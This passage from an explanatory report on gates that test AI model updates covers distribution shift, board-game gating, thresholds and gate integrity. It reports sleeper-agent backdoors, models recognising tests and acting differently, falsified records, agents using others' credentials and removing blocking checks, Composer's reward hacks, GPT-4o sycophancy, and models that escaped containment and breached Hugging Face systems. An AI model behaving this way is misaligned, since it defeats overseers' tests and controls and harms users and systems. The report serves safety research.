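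SPIN therefore assumes directly that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve, apart from independent noise. The curve must be a combination of functions chosen in advance, such as waves of different lengths. The policies that collected the data must also have given every action some minimum probability, and the agent's actions must not cause the environment to change. Even then, the stated confidence level is exact only in the limit of infinitely many episodes.

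The researchers tested SPIN in a simulated recommender system where users' interests changed with the seasons. They set the permitted error rate at 5%. The table shows how often each method chose a policy worse than the original.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Gate that assumes no change | Prediction without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
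| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

SPIN stayed close to its target but exceeded it slightly at the two higher speeds. The ordinary gate made the most errors when conditions changed slowly. Faster change made its data noisier, which lowered the confidence it calculated for each candidate, so it kept the original policy more often. Because SPIN is more conservative, it improved less than the ordinary gate when nothing changed, by an average of 0.62 compared with 0.85. At speed 1, SPIN improved more, by 0.28 compared with 0.12.

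SPIN also kept its error rate near 5% in a diabetes simulation where performance did not exactly follow the assumed kind of curve. But Chandak and colleagues warn that SPIN is not reliably safe when performance changes suddenly. For a language model, a new method of misuse that spreads within a day could cause such a change. Users may also change their requests in response to the model's answers, which breaks the assumption that the model does not itself cause the changes it faces.

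Developers of language models could still use the main idea by keeping dated batches of prompts, running the incumbent and the candidate on all of them, and checking whether the candidate's advantage shrinks on more recent batches.

### Behaviour that appears only under certain conditions

Models with backdoors are a real counterpart to Model B in the construction. They behave normally until a particular condition is met. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained such models, which they called sleeper agents, and found that the hidden behaviour could survive safety training. Researchers studying sleeper agents and backdoors have found that such behaviour can leave ordinary test scores unchanged.

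*Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026) gives a small example, testing a method in which a language model reviews its own answers for ethical problems and then trains on better alternatives. The method did not detect the hidden behaviour of a sleeper agent based on Llama 3 8B, because the model showed no misalignment on ordinary ethical questions. When the condition that triggers the behaviour was present, the method recognised and corrected the harmful answers.

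An update gate can likewise pass a candidate with a backdoor as often as an equally skilled candidate without one, and stricter confidence levels do not help. A backdoored candidate that passes becomes the incumbent, and later candidates may inherit the backdoor. An audit set drawn from the same source as the gate set would also miss the backdoor.

The condition does not have to be secret or deliberate. Some failures appear only in long tasks, where a series of individually permitted actions can lead to a harmful result. In July 2026, OpenAI described incidents of this kind with a model built for long-running work and said it had paused internal use of the model. The company recommended that tests match the kinds and lengths of tasks in real use.

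### When a model recognises the test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that signs of it increased during an experimental reinforcement-learning run in the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model's written reasoning identified the test as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The run did not train on alignment tests, and the share stayed at zero on capability tests.

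Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed this up in March 2026 in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, where they studied a broader habit, "metagaming", in which a model reasons about scoring or oversight that is not part of the task. Later alignment training did not reliably remove it. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% of answers to 58.3%. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

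Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the apparent success in the second result meant that the model had better motives or that it had stopped writing down its reasoning about the test. A gate that counts misaligned actions would accept the model in either case.

Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for a gate if the awareness grows from one update to the next. Suppose the incumbent model gives harmful answers to 4% of prompts in real use and the candidate to 4.8%. Suppose also that the incumbent recognises 2% of test prompts as tests and the candidate 20.6%, and that both always answer those prompts safely. The measured rates of harmful answers would then be 3.92% for the incumbent and 3.81% for the candidate, so the gate would rank the more harmful model as safer.

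peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large difference between two successive versions of an Anthropic model. In a task with an opportunity to cheat, a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. With the line, the newer version appears 46 points better, but without it the difference is 23 points. These results come from a couple of days' work on one test environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

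A model can recognise a test and still behave worse in it than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen, two OpenAI researchers, tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

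The gap may be partly due to the models misjudging the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores on this test also tended to do better in real use. This is encouraging for gates that compare a candidate with the model it would replace, since a bias that affects both equally cancels out. The bias does not cancel out when the gate uses a fixed limit, such as at most 2% harmful answers.

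Developers can measure how recognisable their tests are. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

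Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. The finding came from Neo Research. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

*EvalDetectBench* measures how well a model can recognise a test when asked, but not how often it considers on its own whether it is being tested, or changes its behaviour as a result. Counting remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning does not settle this either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of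 each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did.

Some of the internal signal that appears to show a model recognising a test may instead reflect the style of benchmark questions. Still, a model's rarely mentioning tests is weak evidence that it has not recognised one. Rejecting candidates because they mention tests could also favour models that recognise tests without mentioning them.

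### Models that keep learning in use

The guarantee at the start of this section also assumes that the weights stay fixed after the test. If a model keeps learning from its users, they will soon be using a version that nobody has tested. Even updates too small to measure individually can add up to serious harmful drift.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping a learning model within a measurable distance of the version that passed, and repeating the evaluation when it drifts too far. This can provide a real bound if the distance measures behaviour. Let $D$ be the KL divergence between the tested and current models' probabilities for complete answers, averaged over prompts from $P$. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, the rate of harmful answers on those prompts can rise by at most

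$$\sqrt{D/2}$$

With $D = 0.01$, the bound is 7.1 percentage points. Even this loose bound allows an average divergence of only 0.00002 per token over a 500-token answer. The bound also applies only to prompts from $P$. Limiting how far the weights move does not by itself give such a bound, because a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

A simpler solution is for developers to freeze the model that serves users while a copy learns from users' conversations. The copy replaces the served model only after it passes the update gate, so users always interact with a model that has passed a test. However, users get new knowledge later, and the gate still needs suitable questions.

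The Initiative also proposes keeping detailed logs of what the model learned and separating the stable parts responsible for safety from the parts that learn. Logs would help developers trace a failure to particular updates. Separation would be harder because these parts share the same weights in ordinary language models.

Repeated evaluation also creates a problem if the test conversations enter the training data, because the model could then learn to pass the evaluation without becoming safer in general. Developers therefore need to exclude those conversations from training.

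### Adding evidence beyond the gate set

Varied and refreshed tests can cover situations that the first gate set missed. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in real use, and found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. It warns that the next generation of models may easily recognise an environment as artificial even if it seems realistic to the current one. When developers refresh a gate set, they should also run the incumbent on the new questions. Otherwise, a candidate could look better or worse only because the questions changed.

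More realistic tests do not remove the problem. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has built scenarios from real internal transcripts and realistic computer systems. But the company says its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, so it plans to keep using other kinds of evidence too.

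One alternative is to have AI agents search for failures. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. Such a search can find rare conditions that random prompts would miss, but it does not provide a failure rate, because the agents choose situations where they expect problems. Finding nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

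A model's internal activity could provide evidence that depends less on the choice of prompts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking after every batch of updates whether the internal features behind refusals are still intact. This might detect damage before the model's answers change. But researchers do not yet have mature methods for tracking these features as a model learns, and internal detectors can also fail under distribution shift. The detector by Nghiem and colleagues, for example, was much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of training.

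Independent evaluators from outside the company can also re-evaluate a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving them access similar to that of employees, so that they can check a model's alignment throughout its life. The paper calls for continuous assessments, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes.

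Monitoring provides evidence from real use, including groups and situations that nobody anticipated. In the language-group example, a monitor that checks 10,000 random answers a day would find about 520 harmful ones instead of the usual 200, so the problem would be obvious on the first day. This assumes that the monitor detects harmful answers in that language.

By then, some users have received those answers. If the model handles a million requests a day, the update causes about 32,000 extra harmful answers on the first day. Sending only 1% of requests to the new model at first would reduce this to about 320 and still give the monitor 10,000 answers to check.

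## What strict gates cost in lost exploration

A gate that never accepts a worse model can still lead to a worse final result. Every decision takes computing time, and the gate rejects some good candidates because a limited test cannot confirm small gains. It also blocks improvements that a model can reach only by first getting worse. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a greedy gate finished ahead of the much stricter TRUST in two of six settings.

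### A loss of two points before a gain of six

Suppose the incumbent solves 70% of its tasks. One update teaches it a new way to lay out its reasoning, and its score falls to 68% because it still uses the method clumsily. The next update makes it good at the method and raises the score to 74%. Without the first update, the second would achieve nothing, because it improves a method the incumbent doesn't use. Training is path-dependent because what a model can learn next depends on which changes it has already kept.

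The table compares three gates, assuming that they measure scores exactly.

| Gate | Score after both updates | Training between checks | Largest possible loss at the end of ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (no loss allowed) | 70% | 1 update | None |
| Margin of 2 points below the incumbent | 74% | 1 update | 20 points |
| No loss allowed, checked every second update | 74% | 2 updates | None |

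The strict gate rejects the first update, so the model never reaches the second. The gate with a margin accepts both, but it would also accept ten two-point losses in a row.

Checking every second update prevents lasting losses in the score but sets no limit on temporary ones. The first update could cut the score to 30%, or raise the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 30%, and the gate would not detect it if the second update reversed the change. This gate also depends on luck, because a check that falls between the loss and the gain rejects the loss just as the strict gate does.

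Real gates need wider margins than the table suggests. If a gate requires 95% confidence that the loss is smaller than two points, a candidate that loses exactly two points will pass at most 5% of the time. If the test has 1,000 questions and the two models' results differ on 10% of them, this candidate would need a margin of about 4.5 points to pass 80% of the time. Ten updates could then lose up to 45 points in total.

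TRPO can cross a dip like this one because it limits the size of each step without testing the new policy on fresh tasks.

### Limiting harm and letting skill fall

Developers can also gate only on safety. Suppose a gate accepts any model that answers at most 2.5% of risky prompts harmfully. If the three models in the example have rates of 2.0%, 2.1% and 1.9%, the gate accepts both updates, and would still accept both if the first had lowered skill by 20 points.

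A gate with one condition rejects fewer good candidates than a gate with two. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has a 64% chance of passing both.

But a safety gate can still block updates that would eventually lead to a safer model. Suppose developers want a model to recognise dangerous chemistry questions. The first update teaches it more chemistry and raises its harmful-answer rate to 4%, and the second teaches it to refuse such questions and lowers the rate to 1%. The gate rejects the first update, even though the final model would have been safer than the one they started with. Loosening the limit to 4% would allow the first update, but the gate would then also accept models that stay at 4%.

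Training also needs a limit on how far skill can fall. A model that refuses every request would pass the safety test, and in reinforcement learning a much weaker policy produces worse attempts to learn from, so it may not recover. A loose limit, such as ten points below the starting model, prevents a collapse while leaving room for temporary losses.

### Gates in board games

Board games offer the clearest practical comparison, because developers have built similar programs with and without a gate. These programs learn by self-play, in which a neural network plays many games against itself, using a search to look ahead at promising moves. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game.

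In DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, each new network played the best one so far and took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of the games. AlphaZero, its successor for chess, shogi and Go, dropped this gate and always used the latest network. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero outperformed the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a million-step training run that replaced the self-play network every 1,000 steps. Testing each replacement in a 400-game match would have taken about 400,000 games.

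Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, kept AlphaGo Zero's gate and required a new network to win 55% of 400 games. KataGo, another open-source Go program, has a looser gate that requires a new network to win only 100 of 200 games, as its developer David Wu explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

In *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*, Linscott (2018) announced that Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer chess project, would replace its 55% rule and accept networks up to 50 Elo points weaker. On the Elo rating scale, a 35-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of games.

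The next table shows how often networks of different strengths would pass each gate. It assumes that games are independent and have no draws, and that a Leela Chess Zero match has about 600 games.

| Gate | 20 Elo weaker | Equally strong | 20 Elo stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 0.1% | 2.6% | 21% |
| KataGo | 23% | 53% | 81% |
| Leela Chess Zero, after the change | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

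Leela Zero's gate almost never accepts a weaker network, but it also rejects about four out of five networks that are 20 Elo stronger. KataGo's gate accepts most networks that are 20 Elo stronger, along with about a quarter of those that are 20 Elo weaker.

Results close to the threshold can easily change. The 2019 forum post *LZ's progression* listed two results for the same pair of Leela Zero networks, a pass with 55.08% after 708 games and a failure with 53.95% after 923. If the second count continued the first, the extra 215 games split 108 to 107. Nobody in the discussion knew why the match had run so long.

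The time a gate takes depends mainly on how much training happens between checks. KataGo's main run used two of its 28 graphics processors for gating, or about 7%. In *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), each cycle of a Go program had 2,000 self-play games and 400 gate games, so the gate accounted for a sixth of all games.

The share was larger still in the program for small boards in *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (Wang, Emmerich and colleagues, 2020). With the default settings, each round had 50 self-play games and 40 comparison games. The researchers kept the comparison in some experiments to recognise improvements reliably, but dropped it in others because this "saves a lot of time". In the experiments without it, they found that when the budget is limited, running many short rounds works better than doing more work within each round. A gate adds the most work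 to that kind of schedule, because the comparison is repeated every round.

### What dropping the gate did to learning

AlphaZero shows that a self-play program can become extremely strong without a gate. *Minigo* reports that its open-source reproduction of AlphaZero, which also accepted every new network, could play evenly against the gated Leela Zero after ten days of training on 800 of Google's AI chips.

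Neither result shows how much the gate slows training. AlphaZero also differed from AlphaGo Zero in how it handled board symmetries and random moves, and Minigo used far more hardware than most volunteer projects could afford. KataGo used a gate and still surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Wu attributes this efficiency to other changes, such as making most self-play searches shorter and training the network to predict who will own each point on the board. The guide to KataGo's training software describes the gate as optional.

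A gate can make progress steadier. SAI, another Go program, was trained on small boards without a gate. Its developers found the method robust, although the program's strength oscillated. Minigo's developers also saw large differences in strength between successive networks, and they sometimes returned to an earlier network by hand when a run stalled.

As a compromise, SAI's developers train ten candidates in each generation, let each play 50 games against the current network, and promote the best, even if it wins less than half. This rule promotes a new network every generation and usually avoids the worst candidates. But the winning score is a poor measure of the chosen network's strength, because even if all ten candidates were exactly as strong as the current network, the best would win about 61% of its games by luck. The developers therefore play further matches to measure its strength.

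### A dispute over regressions

The discussion after Linscott's announcement shows why developers find it hard to tell whether loosening the gate helps. Supporters of a looser gate argued that a strict one can trap a network in a local optimum, where every small change makes it weaker although much stronger networks exist further away. One user noticed a possible case of a temporary loss of strength. A recent network had started to prefer three minor pieces (bishops and knights) to a queen, which earlier versions had not done, but it eventually lost those games.

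Critics pointed out that three successive networks had passed with measured losses of 46, 28 and 18 Elo, a total of 92, while the gate had rejected a single network for a loss of 56. Lyudmil Antonov, a statistician, estimated that the project had needed about 30 networks to return to its earlier level. He acknowledged that the slowdown had begun before the rule changed.

Michel Van den Bergh replied that the project's progress graph could not settle the question. The developers used the same matches to select networks and measure progress, which biased the measurement. If all networks were equally strong, half would still appear to gain, and a gate that kept only those would produce a rising graph without real improvement. The matches also used only a few openings, which changed over time, so adding up the differences between successive networks was misleading.

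Direct matches were also inconclusive. Network 92 was about 20 Elo ahead of network 83, the previous peak, but another tester found network 94 about 40 Elo behind network 83 after 64 games with a set of standard openings. The margin of error for 64 games is roughly 85 Elo either way. A separate audit with fixed openings and thousands of games would have been far more informative.

The participants largely agreed that a gate is useful for catching broken networks. A programming error or severe overfitting can weaken a network by hundreds of Elo points, and even a very loose gate will reject it. One participant, Dorus Peelen, also suggested separating two decisions that AlphaGo Zero's gate combined. Developers could let almost every new network generate training games, but use a strict test to choose the strongest one for other purposes.

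### Why playing strength says little about safety

AlphaZero's success without a gate does not show that other systems can safely go without one. In self-play, a bad network harms nobody. It loses some games and wastes computing time, and the next network can learn from its mistakes. A language model that acts on the internet or answers users can do damage before developers replace it.

A board game's score measures everything the developers want, but a language model's task score can rise while the model becomes more harmful.

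Even within the game, a gate can miss serious weaknesses. KataGo can beat top human players, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that uses opponents trained specifically to exploit it. KataGo's gate plays each network against the one before it. If both share a weakness that neither exploits, the match will not reveal it, however many games they play.

### Testing several different candidates

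Developers can recover some of the lost exploration by testing more candidates. If a good candidate has a 21% chance of passing the gate, the chance that at least one of four equally good candidates passes is 61%, assuming independent results. But if each of four useless candidates has a 2.6% chance of passing, the chance of a false acceptance rises to 10%, so developers have to correct for the number of tests.

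Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, built a reinforcement-learning method around this idea. Each round takes these steps:

1. The approved policies collect 40 episodes between them, divided as evenly as possible.
2. The method adds a fifth of the episodes to its training data and the rest to its test data.
3. It trains one candidate on all the training data and others on random resamples, which makes them differ.
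4. It tests every candidate by importance weighting, with a correction that limits the expected share of false acceptances among those that pass.
5. All the candidates that pass collect the next episodes. If none passes, the current policies continue.

Collecting data with several policies also makes the gate less biased towards small changes. Importance weighting is most precise for candidates close to the policy that collected the data, so a gate that relies on a single policy's data tends to approve only candidates similar to that policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that dividing the episodes equally among several policies is the best way, in the worst case, to even out the precision across candidates. The average variance of the estimates stays the same as when the method picks one of the policies at random.

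They compared the method with a gate that tests one candidate per round. In a small grid world, where an agent must find the shortest route to a goal, the method approved an optimal policy after 16 rounds on average, compared with 22 for the single-candidate gate. It succeeded in all 50 runs, while the other gate failed in five. With the method, total reward over the whole run was 12% higher in the grid world, 5% higher in Mountain Car and 3% higher in Acrobot, a simulation of a swinging two-part arm. Fewer than 5% of the policies it tested were wrongly declared safe.

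<br>

Running several new policies at once reduces safety, because some of them may be worse than the current best. The method compares candidates with a cautious estimate of the average performance in all the test data collected so far, including data from the first, weaker policies. After a long period of improvement, a candidate could therefore pass even if it is clearly worse than the policies now in use. The method also reuses old test data in later rounds, as does the repeated procedure by Thomas and colleagues.

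Developers can correct for several tests without making each one much stricter. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) argue in *CSPI-MT* that existing safety checks are often so strict that developers have to keep the old policy. They test several cutoffs at once for rules that treat everyone whose score exceeds the cutoff. Two similar cutoffs treat most people alike, so their estimated results tend to err in the same direction. A joint confidence bound accounts for this and is less strict than dividing the error rate by the number of cutoffs. Models trained from the same incumbent would often have correlated results too.

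### Keeping versions that did not win

A rejected model can still be a useful starting point. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It picks an agent from the archive, has a language model produce a changed version, tests that version and adds it to the archive if it still works. An agent that scores lower than its parent can therefore have a better descendant later. The system raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, from 20% to 50%, and did better than a version without the archive. However, it changed only the agents' code and left the language model's weights fixed.

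The same approach could apply to weights, though each saved version of a large model takes a lot of storage. In the example with a temporary loss, the 68% model would go into the archive while the 70% model remained the incumbent. The 74% model, trained from the archived one, would then pass the strict gate and replace the incumbent.

An archive also preserves harmful tendencies, which a descendant may inherit in a form that the gate set does not detect. Developers can reduce this risk by archiving models that failed only on skill and discarding those that failed on safety. More lines of descent also require more tests, each of which uses part of the error budget.

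A simpler option is to train on an isolated branch. Developers copy the incumbent into a closed environment, train the copy for several updates and apply the gate only to the final result. Users keep using the incumbent throughout, so the copy can go through a period of poor skill or even unsafe behaviour without affecting them. This would make the path in the chemistry example possible.

The protection depends on the environment, which a model may escape if the developers have made a mistake. The final candidate has also changed more since the last check, including in ways the gate set doesn't measure. If it fails, developers lose the whole branch and may find it harder to identify the update that caused the problem.

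### Measuring losses from a fixed baseline

A gate that accepts scores within a set margin below a fixed baseline allows temporary losses without letting them add up. With a baseline of 70% and a margin of two points, the gate would accept both the 68% and the 74% model, and further updates could never take the score below 68%.

However, the gate would now allow a fall from 74% back to 68%. Developers can prevent this by comparing each candidate with every accepted model, as BAC does. Once the gate has accepted the 74% model, it rejects any candidate that scores below 72%. This protects progress but rules out any later path on which the score must fall by more than two points.

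A fixed baseline also limits the rate of harmful answers, but the rate can rise to that limit and stay there for the rest of the run. Developers therefore have to choose a margin they would accept as a permanent increase in harm, even if they intend it only for temporary losses.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs and how often candidates are bad. Let $C_A$ be the cost of a false acceptance, $C_R$ the cost of a false rejection and $x$ the test result. Accepting the candidate has an expected cost of $P(\text{bad} \mid x)\,C_A$, and rejecting it costs $(1-P(\text{bad} \mid x))\,C_R$ on average. Accepting is cheaper when

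$$P(\text{bad} \mid x) < \frac{C_R}{C_R + C_A}$$

Suppose 80 of every 100 candidates are good and give harmful answers to 2% of risky prompts, while the other 20 are bad and give them to 4%. A false rejection wastes one day of training. A false acceptance wastes 50 days, because developers usually train for 50 more days before they discover the problem and have to go back. The gate should therefore accept a candidate if the probability that it is bad is below 1/51, or about 2%.

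The gate tests each candidate on 1,000 prompts and accepts it if the number of harmful answers does not exceed a limit.

| Limit | Good candidates rejected, out of 80 | Bad candidates accepted, out of 20 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35.3 | 0.01 | 36 days |
| 22 | 22.2 | 0.02 | 23 days |
| 25 | 8.8 | 0.13 | 15 days |
| 28 | 2.6 | 0.54 | 30 days |
| 30 | 1.0 | 1.16 | 59 days |

A limit of 25 loses the fewest days on average. A candidate with 25 harmful answers has a 1.5% probability of being bad, and one with 26 has a 3.1% probability. The best limit would be 22 if a false acceptance lost 500 days, and 28 if it lost only five.

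The best limit also depends on the share of bad candidates. If that share rose from 20% to 40%, the best limit would fall from 25 to 23. Van den Bergh made the same point about chess networks, where the best cutoff depends on how common improvements and regressions are. He added that developers cannot know these frequencies accurately and that they are likely to change quickly during training, which is why statisticians traditionally prefer a strict cutoff.

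Some harms can't sensibly be weighed against days of training. For these, developers can set the highest acceptable chance of accepting a bad candidate and choose the loosest limit that meets it. Keeping that chance below 0.1% for each bad candidate would require a limit of 21, and the gate would then reject 36% of good candidates.

A larger test reduces both kinds of error. With 2,000 prompts and a limit of 54, the total loss per 100 candidates falls from 15 days to about two. The extra prompts are therefore worth running if they take less than 13 days for all 100 candidates.

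## Running gates in real training programmes

A well-chosen threshold is useless if the candidate model can alter the test, or if managers can install a rejected model unnoticed. The tests also need to run somewhere safe, because nobody yet knows how the candidate will behave.

### Keeping the gate out of the candidate's reach

Wu and colleagues divide a self-improving system into two parts. One part contains the model, the training procedure and the task code, which may change. The other is a "protected verification layer" containing the evaluator, access to test data, the program that makes the decision and the record of the error budget. No candidate may rewrite or bypass this layer, and the proof assumes that it works correctly.

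Developers also fix the order of work. They first freeze the candidate, the incumbent, the score and the rule. They then number the test and deduct its share of the error budget before looking at any results. This prevents a team from seeing a bad result, calling the test a trial run and starting again. Before installing an accepted candidate, they check that its weights are the ones they tested. A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, is enough because it changes if even one weight does.

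An ordinary candidate is a file of numbers and can't edit anything, but an AI agent that writes training code and launches runs may also have permission to change the grader. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that optimises its own score may face pressure to weaken the rule that constrains it. Their guarantee therefore requires gate integrity, which means that the gate must stay fixed or every permitted change to it must preserve the same limits.

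Wang and colleagues list three ways to protect a gate. Developers can make it unchangeable, have something outside the system enforce it, or require any change to the gate to pass a second gate. The last option leads to a regress, because the second gate needs protection too, and they don't claim to have solved this.

Making a gate unchangeable would also preserve its mistakes. *Enmo Safety* describes a gate that had to be repaired after a missing answer made it reject a revision. A practical compromise is to let people repair the gate but give agents no access to it, and to apply each repair only to later tests. After any such change, Wu and colleagues require a new argument that the tests are valid.

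### Who may overrule the result

Developers also need to record in advance who may overrule the gate, and in which direction. Suppose the test passes 5% of bad candidates. If experts can veto a candidate that passed, that figure can only fall. If managers can install candidates that failed, and do so with one in ten of the bad ones, the share of bad candidates installed rises to

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 14.5\%$$

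Vetoing candidates that passed the gate discards some good ones but leaves the error guarantee intact. Installing a candidate that failed breaks the guarantee, so it should require a new test or at least a written reason from a named person.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders make the final decision to approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. This makes clear who is responsible, but the leaders can be stricter or more lenient than the advisers recommend. The framework mostly concerns deployment, but it also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, the highest risk level, even if the company has no plans to deploy it.

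### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI installed an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review before the launch:

| Check | Result |
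|---|---|
| Tests of skills and behaviour on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the review |

The company launched the update, trusting the good scores over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had not identified the problem either. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. Tests for deception and false statements existed, but the company used them mainly to track progress.

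The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately could not have revealed such a combined effect.

Another weakness of the user trial was that the company judged the update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had used in training. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, sycophancy raises ratings in both training and the trial, and a larger trial would only have measured the gain more precisely.

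The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Having the old model ready shortened the episode, but some users had the faulty version for four or five days.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the trial results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, run an early trial with volunteers and give more weight to hands-on testing. A veto based on qualitative evidence cannot let more bad updates through, but it may stop some good ones, because testers will often find a new model slightly odd.

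### Cursor's five-hour updates

Some developers update a model far more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer on real use. Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model.
2. It turns users' reactions into rewards, for example by checking whether they keep the model's edits.
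3. It updates all the weights.
4. It runs the new model on a set of tests and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, users get the new model.

The test in step 4 is an update gate on real weights, and it runs while the product is in use. Speed also matters because training works best on data from the current model. A gate that took several days would leave the next update relying on an older model's answers. Cursor's earlier Tab model, which suggests code as people type, had an even shorter cycle, with only 1.5 to 2 hours needed to install a version and collect data for the next step.

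For Composer 1.5, a comparison between groups of users found that 2.28% more edits stayed in the users' code and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied reply. These gains show that the whole process can improve a model, but not how many bad updates the gate stopped.

A five-hour cycle allows up to 144 updates in 30 days. If each update lost a tenth of a point and the gate compared each model only with the previous one, the model could lose about 14 points in a month. This gradual decline is called bio-creep. Detecting a single loss that small using Hoeffding's inequality would take millions of questions. Comparing the current model with the one from a month earlier would reveal the total loss with far fewer questions.

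The training also produced two reward hacks. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make such errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward. It also learned to ask users for clarification instead of making risky edits, since the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues caught the second problem when monitoring showed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits. They corrected the reward in both cases. Rejecting the latest weights instead would have left the same incentive in place for the next update.

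Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users, who complain when the work isn't done. Real use also helps with the problem of evaluation awareness, which Cursor's Federico Cassano describes in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. But the argument holds only if the reward captures what users really want. The GPT-4o update failed partly because users' immediate approval was a poor guide to what was good for them.

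### When testing a candidate causes harm

A gate has to run a candidate model before it can reject it, and that run can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a gate that only checks releases would not have covered it.

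Citing reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, Charnock and colleagues trace recent incidents to weaknesses in developers' internal monitoring and containment. These weaknesses let AI agents evade oversight, escape closed test environments and reach outside systems.

OpenAI ran the July tests without many of the safeguards it uses in its products, to find out what the models could do. In a later test, running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Testing with the safeguards is therefore safer, but it reveals less about the weights.

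Monitoring largely avoids this trade-off, because a monitor that only watches does not change the results. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they did not cover these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with the benefit of hindsight, having studied the incident closely.

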